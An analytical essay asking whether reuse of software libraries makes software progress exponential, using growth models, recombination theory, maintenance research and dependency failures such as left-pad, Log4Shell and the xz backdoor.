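# Can the reuse of software libraries make software progress exponential?

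## What libraries are and what exponential feedback would mean

A software library is code that someone writes once so that many programs can use it. A programmer who needs a chart, for example, can call a charting library in a line or two instead of working out where every pixel goes. Manufacturers sold early computers with little or no software and left customers to write it themselves, as Derek Jones recounts in *Ecosystems as major drivers of software development*. By 2018, in his judgement, a fairly short Python program could do a huge amount because it relied mostly on third-party code.

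Programmers who write libraries also use them. Some forecasters conclude that the stock of libraries compounds, because each library reduces the work of writing the next program and some of those programs become libraries. Critics answer that shared code breaks and needs upkeep, which reduces the gains. Others hold that software progress depends mostly on hardware progress. A different loop, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, follows similar mathematics but has different inputs, so evidence for one loop is not evidence for the other.

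### One program and what it imports

In 2019 astronomers published the first image of a black hole, made with the Event Horizon Telescope, an array of eight ground-based radio telescopes. One of the programs built for this work, eht-imaging, simulates the telescope's data and reconstructs images from them. Anyone can install it with one short command. The June 2026 version is a download of about 400 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs, according to the page *ehtim (eht-imaging)* on PyPI, the public registry of Python code. The program is so small because it relies on eight libraries written by other people, which the same command installs: numpy, scipy, matplotlib, astropy, ephem, future, h5py and pandas.

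The NumPy project's account of the black hole image describes what some of these libraries do. NumPy supplies arrays, the large grids of numbers that hold the measurements. Astropy handles astronomy's standard file formats and converts times and coordinates. Matplotlib drew the plots, including the final image. The eht-imaging developers could spend their effort on reconstructing a picture from scattered radio signals, which no general library did.

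Registries such as PyPI distribute libraries as packages, the form in which developers publish them and other people install them. A package includes a description of itself along with its code. For npm, the registry for JavaScript, *About packages and modules* defines a package as a file or folder described by a file named package.json.

A dependency is a package that another package needs in order to work, so NumPy is a dependency of eht-imaging. Dependencies can have their own dependencies. The documentation of pandas, a library for tables of data, lists NumPy and python-dateutil, which does calculations with dates. Searchfox's *dateutil* page lists one requirement for python-dateutil, a package called six. Peterson explains in *Python 2 and 3 compatibility utilities* that six is a single file of code that smooths over the differences between two versions of the Python language. The list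 of libraries for eht-imaging does not mention six, but six is installed with them. It is a transitive dependency of eht-imaging, meaning one required through other packages, in this case pandas and python-dateutil.

A software ecosystem is a large set of packages that depend on one another, together with the people who write and maintain them. In *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems*, Decan, Mens and Grosjean (2017) counted more than 830,000 packages across seven ecosystems in April 2017. The largest, npm, had 462,000, while Cargo, for the then young language Rust, had 9,000. The people are harder to count. According to *Standing on the shoulders of programmers* (Rao, 2021), Katie Bouman, a computer scientist who worked on the black hole image, said that 23,000 people had a part in it. The telescope collaboration has hundreds of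 members, and nearly all the others wrote, maintained or supported free software that the astronomers used.

### Three meanings of software progress

Software progress can mean that there is more code, that a given function costs less to produce, or that software can do new things.

The amount of code is the easiest to measure, since registries record every package and release, but it is also the least informative. NumPy counts as one package, and so does left-pad, a few lines of JavaScript whose sudden removal from npm broke thousands of projects, including some very popular ones. The total also includes the package six, which exists only because Python had two incompatible versions.

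The cost of producing a given function is the time or money a team spends to get a program that does a specified job. Libraries affect this measure most directly. When the cost falls, teams may write less code rather than more, because a team that calls a library doesn't have to write the thousands of lines it would otherwise have needed.

Most people care about software progress in the sense of what software can do, but the contribution of libraries is hardest to isolate in this sense. Faster hardware, for example, lets an old program do more without any change to its code. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) avoid this problem for the open-source chess engine Stockfish by estimating how much less computation each later version needs to play at the same strength. Measured this way, Stockfish's efficiency rises fairly steadily from 2013 to 2024, with a jump in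 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks. A count of packages or lines of code would have missed that jump, because it came from a change of method.

For library reuse to produce exponential progress, more shared code has to lower the cost of writing new programs, and those programs have to be useful enough to add to the stock of code that later programs draw on. A chart of package counts is evidence only about the growth of shared code.

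### A model of the feedback

Economists have a standard equation for processes in which knowledge helps to make more knowledge. The version that Charles Jones (2004) sets out in *Growth and Ideas* concerns ideas in general. For software it becomes:

dS/dt = a · L^λ · S^φ

S is the stock of useful software, and dS/dt is the amount developers add to it per year. L is the number of developers. The constant a is the amount one unit of developers adds per year when the stock equals 1.

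The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much output rises when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of developers doubles output, but if λ is 0.5, it raises output by only about 41%. Jones expects λ to be below 1 because people duplicate one another's work, as when two teams unknowingly write nearly the same library.

The feedback exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly the existing stock speeds up the creation of more, with the number of developers held fixed. It combines two opposing effects. The first is that old work helps new work, which Jones calls the standing on shoulders effect. The second is that people tend to find the most obvious ideas first, which makes the rest harder to find. Jones compares this to fishing in a pond that holds only a hundred fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. In software, NumPy saves every later author from having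 to write arrays, but the benefit of inventing it can be had only once. If the two effects cancel, φ is 0. If the second is stronger, φ is negative.

S stands for the whole stock rather than the stock per developer, which matters because any number of people can share the same code. A later paper, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021), illustrates this with a spreadsheet program. Someone has to write the code once, and a million workers can then use it at the same time, whereas giving each of them a computer takes a million computers.

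To see what φ does, we can hold L constant at 1, start with S = 1, and set a to 0.1 per year. The stock then initially grows at 10% a year, whatever the value of φ.

| φ | S after 10 years | S after 50 years | Growth rate at year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 6 | 1.7% a year |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | about 12 | 2.9% a year |
| 1 | 2.7 | about 148 | 10% a year |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | about 1,024 | 20% a year |

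Only φ = 1 gives exponential growth, meaning a constant percentage increase per year and therefore a constant doubling time. At φ = 1.1 the growth rate keeps rising, and the formula reaches infinity in year 100. No real stock of software can be infinite, so the result means only that growth would accelerate until something outside the equation stopped it. Whitfill and Wu (2025) apply the same equation to AI algorithms in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and regard a φ above 1 as "fairly implausible", since it would let a fixed human workforce produce explosive growth unaided.

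In the row for φ = 0.5, the same number of developers add three and a half times as much per year in year 50 as they did at the start, purely because they have more to build on. Yet the growth rate has dropped from 10% to under 3%. Hardly anyone disputes that libraries help programmers, but that shows at most that φ is above 0. Exponential growth from feedback alone requires a much stronger effect, in which doubling the stock doubles what the same number of people add to it each year.

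Jones (2004) finds little intuition or evidence for an exponent of exactly 1 in the production of ideas. He calls such assumptions knife-edge, because a slightly smaller exponent makes growth fade and a slightly larger one makes it explode. He adds that any model of sustained exponential growth must contain a relation of this kind somewhere. He prefers to place it in population, since people reproduce in proportion to their number.

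The objection has less force over a few decades than over centuries. With φ = 0.95 and the other numbers as before, the stock reaches about 87 after fifty years and still grows at 8% a year, which would be hard to distinguish from a true exponential in all but a few data sets. The same difficulty arises when φ is above 1. In the ten-year column, the path that stays exponential reaches 2.7 and the path that eventually blows up reaches 2.9. So the useful question for software is whether φ is near 1, and a short record is not enough to answer it.

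The equation also leaves out decay, though real packages stop working when the code around them changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge a corresponding gap in their version, where methods that suit a small AI model may work badly for a larger one, and mention that a depreciation term could fill it. With such a term, a fixed number of developers and φ below 1, the stock would stop growing once repairs and replacements took up all the developers' time.

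### Why an exponential curve does not prove feedback

Suppose now that φ is 0.5 and λ is 1, but that the number of developers grows by 5% a year. The growth rate of the stock is a · L^λ / S^(1−φ). It can stay constant only if the top and the bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, and this happens when the stock grows at

g = λn / (1 − φ)

where n is the growth rate of the number of developers. Here that comes to 5% divided by 0.5, or 10% a year. From any other starting rate the stock settles toward 10%: if it grows faster, the denominator outruns the numerator and slows it down, and if it grows more slowly the reverse happens.

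With the table's starting values, the stock with φ = 0.5 and a growing workforce follows exactly the same path as the stock with φ = 1 and a constant workforce. Both grow at 10% a year from the first day and reach about 148 after fifty years, so an observer could not tell them apart from the curve alone. If the number of developers stopped growing in year 50, the stock with φ = 0.5 would slow to 5% a year within twenty years and to under 3% within fifty, while the stock with φ = 1 would continue to grow at 10%.

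Computer chips are a real example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, a regularity known as Moore's law. Jones (2021) reports that by the end of that period, a doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. If φ had been 1, the growth rate should also have risen 18-fold, but it stayed at about 35% a year. His estimate corresponds to a φ of about 0.8, which is strong feedback but too weak to have kept growth exponential without ever-larger research effort. Steady exponential growth therefore counts against φ = 1 when research effort is increasing.

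This inference assumes that additional effort adds something, meaning that λ is well above 0, and Erdil and colleagues show how hard that can be to verify. When the stock and the workforce both grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio λ/(1 − φ). In the example above the ratio is 2, which fits both λ = 1 with φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2 with φ = 0.9. For the productivity of the whole United States economy, where researchers and productivity rose almost in step, they calculate that 67 years of data carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. Their fit could not even exclude a λ of 0. The ratio does not isolate what the old stock contributes, but it is still useful for some purposes. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make it central to their analysis of automated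 AI research.

The choice of what to include in L also matters. Erdil and colleagues warn that a study of software efficiency that counts only researchers may miss the growing amount of computation available for experiments. Whitfill and Wu accordingly replace L with a combination of researchers and computing power. Omitting an input can make its effect look like feedback. If the number of developers stayed constant while better machines made each of them 5% more effective every year, the stock would follow the same 10% curve, and someone who counted only developers would wrongly estimate φ as 1.

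Three questions about software therefore need separate answers. Does the stock of shared software grow exponentially once trivial and abandoned packages are excluded? Does a larger stock lower the cost of producing new software, as a feedback loop requires? And how much of the growth is due to outside inputs, especially faster hardware and more developers? Finding exponential growth in the stock would not answer the other two questions.

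## The case that reuse makes progress compound

Three mechanisms could make the savings from shared code grow along with the stock of libraries, as compounding requires.

The time spent writing a library is spread across all the projects that use it. Suppose a charting library takes 1,000 hours to write and saves each project 50 hours. After 20 projects it has saved as much time as it took to write, and if 20,000 projects use it, the writing time comes to three minutes per project. A larger population of programmers also makes narrower libraries worthwhile. A library that took just as long to write but had only five possible users would save less time than it took, but among ten times as many programmers it might find fifty users and save more. Sharing the work does not by itself make progress compound, because once every project that needs charts has the library, the saving stays at 50 hours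 per project.

Better tools make the next tools faster to build, and programmers can spend the hours they save on writing more libraries. If each generation of tools cuts the time for every programming job by 20%, including the job of making the next generation, then after ten generations a job takes about 11% of the original time. The savings multiply because each generation speeds up all the work that remains. Many libraries instead remove one kind of work, such as drawing charts or handling dates. Those savings add up rather than multiply, and they run out when only the new part of a program is left, such as the image reconstruction that the eht-imaging developers had to write themselves.

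Programmers can also combine each new library with all the old ones, so the number of possible programs grows much faster than the number of libraries. Economists have studied this mechanism in the most detail, and it seems to allow the fastest growth.

### Kurzweil's estimate

An early version of the argument, with a number attached, came from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier had complained that software remained brittle and unwieldy while hardware improved exponentially. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that software development was improving exponentially too, only more slowly. He gave credit to "development tools, class libraries, and support systems", which he considered dramatically more effective than those of earlier decades. (Class libraries are libraries for languages that group code into units called classes.)

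His evidence came from his own work, where teams of three or four people now achieved in a few months what 25 years earlier would have taken a dozen or more people at least a year. He estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, while processor price-performance (the calculations per second that a dollar buys) doubled about every year.

The two statements roughly agree. Twelve people working for a year supply 144 person-months of labour. The gain depends on what "a few months" means:

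| The later team | Gain over 25 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 people for 2 months | 24 times | 5.5 years |
| 3 people for 3 months | 16 times | 6.3 years |
| 4 people for 3 months | 12 times | 7.0 years |
| 4 people for 4 months | 9 times | 7.9 years |

Doubling exactly every six years would give a gain of about 18 times, or 12% a year. That is slightly more than in the middle rows, but it is consistent with Kurzweil's "dozen or more" people and "year or more".

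However, the evidence is one developer's recollection of his own projects. It covers only two dates, which is enough to calculate an average growth rate but not to show whether growth was exponential. Productivity could also have grown 16-fold in 25 years if it had risen by the same amount each year.

Part of the gain may come from team size, since large teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating. If λ, the exponent on the number of developers, were 0.5 within these teams, better tools and methods would account for only a seven- or eightfold gain, and the doubling time would be between eight and nine years. Kurzweil also does not separate libraries from other tools, or tools from the faster computers that developers were using by 2001. His other example is speech-recognition software, which fell in price from $5,000 in 1985 to $50 in 2001 while improving greatly. Those figures are what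 customers paid rather than what the software cost to write.

### The arithmetic of combinations

A hundred components can form 4,950 pairs, since each can pair with 99 others and the order does not matter. Two hundred can form 19,900, so doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

The number of possible combinations grows even faster when they can include more than two components. A program can include or leave out each component, so n components allow 2^n selections, and one more component doubles the total. The eight libraries that eht-imaging installs allow 28 pairs and 247 selections of two or more. Matt Clancy writes in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* that 266 components allow about 10^80 selections, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

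Clancy calculates what happens if people test every pair of ideas and 1% of the pairs turn out to be useful. From 100 ideas, the first round yields 49 new ones. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 60 more. For a few rounds the growth looks roughly exponential. But in the sixth round the number of ideas jumps from about 1,900 to more than 17,000, and the seventh begins with 153 million untested pairs.

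The acceleration occurs because each new idea has more existing ideas to pair with as the stock grows. In a stock of 100, a new idea can form 100 pairs, and if 1% of them succeed, it produces about one further idea. In a stock of 1,900, it produces about 19. If software worked this way, φ would be well above 1.

### Why the number of combinations stops mattering

The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on this process. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares research to plant breeding at an agricultural station, which crosses existing varieties to get better ones. The new varieties can then be crossed in turn. The paper also gives the example of Thomas Edison, who combined thousands of filament materials with the rest of his light bulb before he found one that worked.

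Edison's search also shows what the count of combinations leaves out, which is that someone has to try them. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by "our ability to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form". Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate his model in a form that makes the reasoning easy to follow:

new useful ideas per year = H · π(R/H)

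H is the number of new combinations available to try, and R is total research spending, so R/H is the spending per combination. The function π gives the probability that a combination becomes useful at that level of spending. The probability is zero with no spending and rises as spending rises, but each further dollar adds no more than the one before.

As the stock of ideas grows, the number of combinations H grows much faster than the research budget R, so the spending per combination, R/H, falls toward zero. Near zero, π is almost a straight line, so π(R/H) is close to k · R/H for some constant k. Multiplying by H gives approximately k · R, which depends on the research budget but not on the number of combinations.

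Suppose ten developers can each try 100 combinations of libraries a year, and 1% of the combinations work. They will produce ten new components a year whether there are 5,000 untried pairs or 5 million. A fixed number of developers working at a fixed speed add the same amount every year, so φ is 0.

Weitzman's economy still grows exponentially, but the growth comes from a rising research budget rather than from the rising number of possible combinations. Useful ideas raise output, and a constant share of output goes back into research, so the budget grows in proportion to what earlier research achieved. The equivalent in software would be tools that let each developer try twice as many combinations when the stock of libraries doubles. Common formats may help. If two libraries both use NumPy's arrays, for example, a programmer can pass data between them without writing conversion code.

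Clancy reports that Weitzman also considered outcomes on either side of steady exponential growth. Growth can stop altogether if combining ideas gets harder as they accumulate, and it can in theory become infinite if combining them gets easier.

### Searching for the best combination

Weitzman's model sorts ideas into useful and useless ones, but in practice a new charting library is valuable mainly if it is better than the existing ones. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) builds this comparison with existing ideas into a theory of combinations. He treats every combination of ingredients as a recipe whose quality is a random draw, and assumes that people use only the best recipe found so far. Most recipes are poor. Jones recalls that George Akerlof asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream" when his colleague, the economist Paul Romer, presented calculations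 of how many exist.

Finding a better recipe gets harder as the search goes on. After a thousand draws, the chance that the next one beats them all is about one in a thousand. In Clancy's example, quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Beating a quality of 0 takes two tries on average and beating 1 takes about six, but beating 5 takes more than 3 million.

Jones's main result is that the number of recipes can grow fast enough to offset the diminishing returns from adding more of them. If recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, which is a common one, the quality of the best recipe rises with the logarithm of the number of recipes, so going from a thousand recipes to a million only doubles it. But N ingredients make 2^N recipes, and the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N, so doubling the number of ingredients also doubles the quality of the best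 recipe. If the number of ingredients grows by a constant percentage each year, so does that quality.

The result depends on how rare the very good recipes are:

| Distribution of quality | The best recipe rises with | Growth if ingredients grow exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal (very good recipes less rare) | e^√N | Faster than exponential |
| Exponential | N | Exponential, at the same rate as ingredients |
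| Normal | √N | Exponential, at half that rate |
| Gompertz (very good recipes extremely rare) | log N | By a constant amount per year |

Nobody knows which distribution describes software. Even if it is exponential or normal, an enormous number of combinations produces only ordinary exponential growth, and only if the number of ingredients is already growing exponentially. Jones explains the growth in ingredients with the same equation that describes the stock of software S, with φ below 1, so the growth comes from a rising number of researchers.

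In the earlier example, a workforce growing by 5% a year made the stock grow by 10% a year. If recipe quality followed a normal distribution, the best recipe would improve by 5% a year. If the workforce stops growing, the growth rates of the stock and of the best recipe's quality both fall toward zero, even though every new ingredient still doubles the number of recipes.

Jones also assumes, generously, that when researchers add an ingredient, they learn the quality of every recipe that contains it. With 100 ingredients, the next one adds about 10^30 recipes. Clancy points out that if each recipe took real resources to test, progress in Jones's model would slow down, because resources could not grow as fast as the search requires. The assumption makes sense only if researchers can dismiss almost all combinations without trying them. Programmers can dismiss some, since few would think of combining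 a payroll library with a telescope simulator, but they can only consider libraries they know about or can find.

This last limit gives φ a concrete meaning. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) assumes that as knowledge accumulates, each researcher can reach a shrinking share of it. If a researcher could reach the square root of the total, for example, that would be 100 of 10,000 components (1%) but only 1,000 of a million (0.1%). In the simplest case of the model, discoveries rise with the logarithm of the number of combinations within reach, so a researcher's output is proportional to the number of components within reach. In the square-root example, φ is therefore 0.5. It would be 1 only if each researcher could always reach the same share of all components. Good search tools raise φ, so better ways of finding libraries could matter as much as the libraries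 themselves.

### An experiment with logic circuits

None of these models describes how complicated things come to be made from simple ones. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, and his colleague Wolfgang Polak simulated this process in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004). Their technologies were logic circuits, which turn patterns of 0s and 1s into other patterns. Circuits suit a simulation because a computer can work out exactly what any combination of them does.

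The simulation usually began with a single part, a NAND gate, which has two inputs and gives 0 only when both are 1. Arthur and Polak also supplied a list of needs, such as comparing two numbers or adding numbers of up to eight bits (binary digits). At each step the program picked up to 12 existing circuits, wired them together at random and compared the result with the list. It kept a circuit that came closer to meeting a need than any earlier one, or that did the same job at lower cost. That circuit then became a module, which later steps could use as a single part. Arthur and Polak liken the method to software construction, where people build libraries of objects to create further objects.

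Within 250,000 steps, different runs produced circuits that could add two 4-bit numbers, test whether two such numbers were equal and combine eight inputs in various ways. When Arthur and Polak shortened the list to needs related to addition, the program found, within 64,000 steps, a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. That circuit computes one of more than 10^177,554 possible functions with 16 inputs and 9 outputs, so random wiring from scratch would almost certainly not have produced it.

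The intermediate steps were essential. One item on the shorter list was a full adder, which adds two bits and a carried bit, much as a person adds one column of figures by hand. When Arthur and Polak removed it, the program failed to find a circuit for adding even two 2-bit numbers within a million steps. With it on the list, progress came in bursts. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, a later account, Arthur describes long periods when little happened until a key circuit appeared. A full adder might turn up after about 32,000 steps, and adders for 2-, 3- and 4-bit numbers would follow fairly quickly. He suggests that radar might likewise not have developed without radio and the demand for radio communication.

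The experiment is good evidence that keeping useful modules can make otherwise unreachable results possible, but much weaker evidence that growth compounds. Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs, and the more complicated functions on it could be built by repeating patterns of simpler circuits. When they used random functions as goals instead, the program often failed to reach them. Most modules were also of little use as building blocks, while a few went into many later circuits. The network of circuits never grew large, so the runs could not show whether growth would have stayed exponential in the long run. The program also replaced an old module at once and without error in every circuit that contained it, which is far easier than updating a library that thousands of other programs depend on.

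### Recombination in real products

Measurements from outside the laboratory are scarce. The best recent ones come from *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025), a study of patented anti-allergic drugs. Chemists can break a drug molecule down into functional groups, small structures that determine its properties, so Teng could check whether a drug contained a new group or only a new combination of known ones. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of the new drugs were recombinations and 13% introduced a new group. In a model Teng fitted to the industry, preventing recombination reduced growth by 80% in the short run and stopped it in the long run.

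Teng gives software built from reusable libraries as another example of recombination. *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Mészáros and Wachs, 2024) found that programmers' online posts introduced new pairs of libraries at a roughly constant rate, even as new libraries became rarer.

Both results make it plausible that recombination accounts for a large part of innovation, but they do not show that a larger stock speeds it up in proportion. The long-run figure of zero in Teng's model follows from the assumption that new ingredients become ever harder to find, and the number of possible pairs grows far faster than a constant rate of new pairs per post.

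### How strong the feedback has to be

With a fixed group of developers, the stock's doubling time stays constant if φ is 1. If φ is 0.5, each doubling of the stock makes the developers only 41% faster. When the first doubling takes ten years, the next three then take about 14, 20 and 28 years.

The case for compounding therefore needs a φ near or above 1. Existing software has to make developers faster at finding, testing and joining components, roughly in proportion to how much of it there is. It also has to speed up the work that no library yet covers, since that work would otherwise take up more and more of each project. Spreading a library's development cost over more users is not enough, and neither is a growing number of possible combinations if nobody has time to try them.

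Kurzweil estimates that productivity doubled every six years. If libraries and tools caused the whole gain, φ would depend on how fast the stock of useful software grew. It would be 1 if the stock also doubled every six years, but only 0.5 if the stock doubled every three years because the number of developers was rising too. Kurzweil gives no figure for the stock, so his estimate can't be used to tell which value is closer to the truth.

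## The case that fragility and upkeep limit the gains

Kurzweil made his estimate in reply to Lanier's *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000). In it, Lanier wrote that computers became about twice as fast for the same money every year and a half. He saw little sign that people were getting better at writing software, and called this the "Great Shame of computer science".

He blamed brittleness, saying that software "breaks before it bends". One wrong character can stop a program from running, while a table with one loose screw still stands. The problem is worst in large programs, because they contain a lot of old code and programmers have to resolve many small incompatibilities between pieces written in different contexts. This weakens the argument from combinations, because any two libraries that could be combined into a new program could also conflict.

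Lanier's main example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so he could search them. Indexing had taken about an hour ten years earlier, but in 2000 it had to run overnight on a much faster laptop, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read disks. This slowdown is weak evidence about software, since a bigger disk usually holds more files to index. Lanier also conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved.

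In 2006 he restated the argument in *The Gory Antigora*, an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. He compared software with DNA. Most small genetic changes have little or no effect, which lets evolution proceed by small steps, but small changes to code too often cause crashes. He added that old software becomes more expensive to change once newer software depends on it. His example is the computer file, an idea that some prominent designers opposed before the mid-1980s and that nearly everything now relies on.

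Eric Raymond, a programmer and advocate of open-source software, disagreed in *Reply to Lanier*, published in the same issue. He wrote that biology is brittle too, but this goes unnoticed because most victims of harmful mutations die before birth. He also argued that lock-in ends when a monopolist raises prices so far that customers leave. Because users of Linux and Apple computers had much less trouble than users of Windows, he concluded that robust software is difficult but possible to build. Lanier answered that evolution can tolerate some harmful mutations as long as small changes have small effects often enough, which he thought was not true of software.

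Raymond's comparison of operating systems is his best point, because it suggests that fragility depends on how people build software and can therefore fall. His argument about lock-in is less convincing for libraries, because most are free and so have no owner who will drive users away by raising the price. Lanier's analogy also has a weakness, because mutations are random while programmers choose and test their changes. Neither Raymond nor Lanier measured how much harm brittleness does.

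### The work that libraries leave over

The computer scientist Frederick Brooks described a limit that is easier to calculate. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulty is working out exactly what a program should do and designing concepts that fit together. Accidental difficulties, such as having to write instructions for a particular machine, are incidental results of the tools of the day rather than mistakes. Brooks thought that most of the big past gains had come from removing accidental difficulties. Most observers credited high-level programming languages, for instance, with making programmers at least five times as productive.

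In a payroll program, libraries can store the records, calculate dates and print the payslips, but someone still has to decide what happens when an employee changes contract in the middle of a month. Libraries therefore mostly remove accidental difficulty. Brooks said this of Unix's shared libraries, because they made it easy to connect programs that people could always have connected in principle. But reuse can also spare people some essential work. NumPy's developers made hard design decisions that its users no longer face, and Brooks himself counted buying a finished product as a way to avoid essential work.

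Suppose that reuse makes a share s of the work on a project free. The rest takes as long as before, so the project can go at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast:

| Share of the work that reuse makes free | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Brooks used the same arithmetic. Removing all accidental work would make programmers ten times as productive only if that work took up at least nine-tenths of their effort, and he doubted that it did. The real speed-up is also lower than the maximum, because programmers have to find, learn and adapt the libraries they use. If libraries cover 90% of a project, but using them takes a tenth of the time writing them would have taken, the project goes 5.3 times as fast instead of ten.

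One reply is that the share can keep rising. The right-hand column has no mathematical limit, but each doubling requires programmers to eliminate half of the remaining work. If productivity doubles every six years, as Kurzweil estimated, a job that took 100 hours at the start has to take less than six hours after 25 years. For φ to equal 1, the work remaining in a typical program would have to halve every time the stock of libraries doubled. If that work cannot fall below some minimum, productivity levels off and φ drops to 0.

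Brooks's own history of payroll software suggests that the minimum amount of essential work can fall. In 1960, a company that bought a $2 million computer felt it could afford another $250,000 for a payroll program that fitted its existing procedures. By the 1980s, a typical office machine cost $50,000, so a $250,000 custom program would have cost five times as much as the computer. Companies bought standard packages instead and changed their payroll procedures to suit them. The packages had hardly become more adaptable, but the buyers had given up some of their requirements, which eliminated the essential work of meeting them.

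Another reply is that reuse makes new kinds of program worthwhile. The formula compares two ways of writing the same program, so it misses programs that nobody would otherwise have written. If an analysis is worth 100 hours of a scientist's time but would take 1,000 hours to program from scratch, the scientist won't do it. If libraries cut the job to 50 hours, the scientist will do it and gain the equivalent of 50 hours. Such programs are a benefit of reuse, but they tend to require new work that no library covers yet, so they don't show that the speed-up can continue indefinitely.

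Brooks was less pessimistic than his title suggests. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade, but he expected many improvements together to bring one eventually. He ruled out a doubling every two years, as in hardware. Kurzweil's six-year doubling is a little more than a threefold gain per decade, which is consistent with Brooks's forecast. The two men differ on whether such gains can keep compounding.

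### Upkeep and software rot

Libraries also need work after their release. Manny Lehman, a researcher at IBM, observed how the company's programs changed and from 1974 summarised the patterns as laws of software evolution. According to the law of continuing change, a program in use has to keep changing or it becomes less useful. This continues until replacing the program is cheaper than changing it again. Rickard's *Laws of Software Evolution* reproduces the 1980 wording. The law of increasing complexity holds that changes make a program more complicated unless someone works to prevent it.

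These laws are generalisations from experience and have exceptions. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) describes a redesign of the Mozilla web browser that made its parts less interdependent, and they stayed that way as the browser grew. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that several studies confirmed three of the laws in most, but not all, open-source projects. Decan and colleagues suspect that similar laws hold for whole ecosystems.

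Lehman also reported that 70% of American spending on software in 1977 went to maintenance, according to the blog andygauge. Some of that spending added to what software could do, because maintenance includes more than repair. Brooks pointed out that users of a successful program ask for new functions, and that a good program outlives the machine it was written for.

Even slow decay can greatly reduce growth. In the earlier example with φ at 0.5 and a fixed number of developers, the stock reached about 12 after fifty years. If 2% of the stock stops working each year, it reaches only 6.6, and it can never exceed 25. With φ = 1, the same decay lowers the growth rate from 10% to 8% a year. Decay therefore rules out lasting growth only where the feedback is too weak to sustain an exponential, or where decay is as fast as the growth it offsets.

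The economist Robin Hanson thinks upkeep can delay a program's decline but seldom prevent it. In *Why Does Software Rot?* he distinguishes a system's content, which people can change without disturbing the rest, from its architecture, which they can't. In a messaging program, adding a new set of emoji changes the content, while spreading the stored messages from one computer to a thousand changes the architecture. Hanson argues that the architecture becomes harder to change as people fit more content to it.

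He was answering the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who pointed out in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015) that Linux had become far more flexible as it grew to more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers. Lemire credited modularity. For example, when a phone makes no sound, the fault is probably in the few thousand lines that control the sound hardware. If old software became inflexible, he argued, every start-up would have to rewrite its database and web server. He concluded that building on existing software improves what people can do "at an exponential rate", but he gave no measurement of that rate.

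Hanson replied that systems like Linux last because their core architecture suits a stable problem. His position is compatible with Lemire's, since Lemire's concerns additions that fit the architecture and Hanson's concerns needs that don't. But Hanson's explanation is hard to test, because anyone can claim that a long-lived program's architecture must have suited its problem. Lemire proposed a better test, comparing whether heavily modified programs decay faster than rarely modified ones. He expected them to decay more slowly, but neither he nor Hanson supplied the data.

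If programs do rot, someone has to pay to replace them. Hanson argues in *After Eating It, Software Will Bite The World* that software companies could neglect upkeep because growing sales would later pay for a complete rewrite. In a shrinking economy, they would have to spend more and more on old code. On this account, replacing old code depends on growth from outside, much as a growing workforce can keep the stock growing exponentially when φ is below 1. Rewriting is also risky, and a post on Simon Willison's blog describes how teams set out to replace an old system and end up running two.

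### When shared packages fail

In March 2016, during a dispute over the name of one of his packages, the programmer Azer Koçulu removed 273 of them from npm. The removed packages included left-pad, which lengthens text by adding characters on the left. Hariri (2016) counted nine lines of code in it. According to npm, hundreds of installations were soon failing every minute, including those of projects that used left-pad only through other packages.

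Another programmer published an identical replacement within ten minutes, but under a new version number. Many installations still failed because a package used by several popular tools required exactly version 0.0.3. npm restored that version from a backup, ending the disruption after two and a half hours. The episode shows that a dependency can save little work compared with the disruption it can cause, but also that people can repair an open ecosystem quickly when they know exactly what is missing.

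Repairs took far longer after December 2021, when the public learned of a flaw in Log4j, a Java library that programs use to record events and errors. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, could let attackers run their own code on a machine by getting a program to record a specially written line of text. Google (2021) first counted 35,863 affected packages in Maven Central, the main registry for Java, or more than 8% of the total, compared with 2% for the average security flaw there. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Google later revised its figures to cover only log4j-core, so the first count was too high.

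Only about 7,000 of the packages in that count used Log4j directly. The others got it through their dependencies, most of them five levels down, according to Dark Reading's *The Log4j Flaw Will Take Years to Be Fully Addressed* (2021). The developers of each package in such a chain may have to wait for a repaired version of the package one level below. A US government review board found that attackers exploited the flaw less than experts had feared, but expected it to persist for years or even decades. According to Cybersecurity Dive, one federal department spent 33,000 hours dealing with the flaw, roughly a year's work for 16 people.

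In 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz, a widely used set of data compression tools, and discovered that someone had hidden a backdoor in it that would let an attacker take over machines through the login program. The login program itself did not need xz, but some versions of Linux used a modified copy that loaded another library that did.

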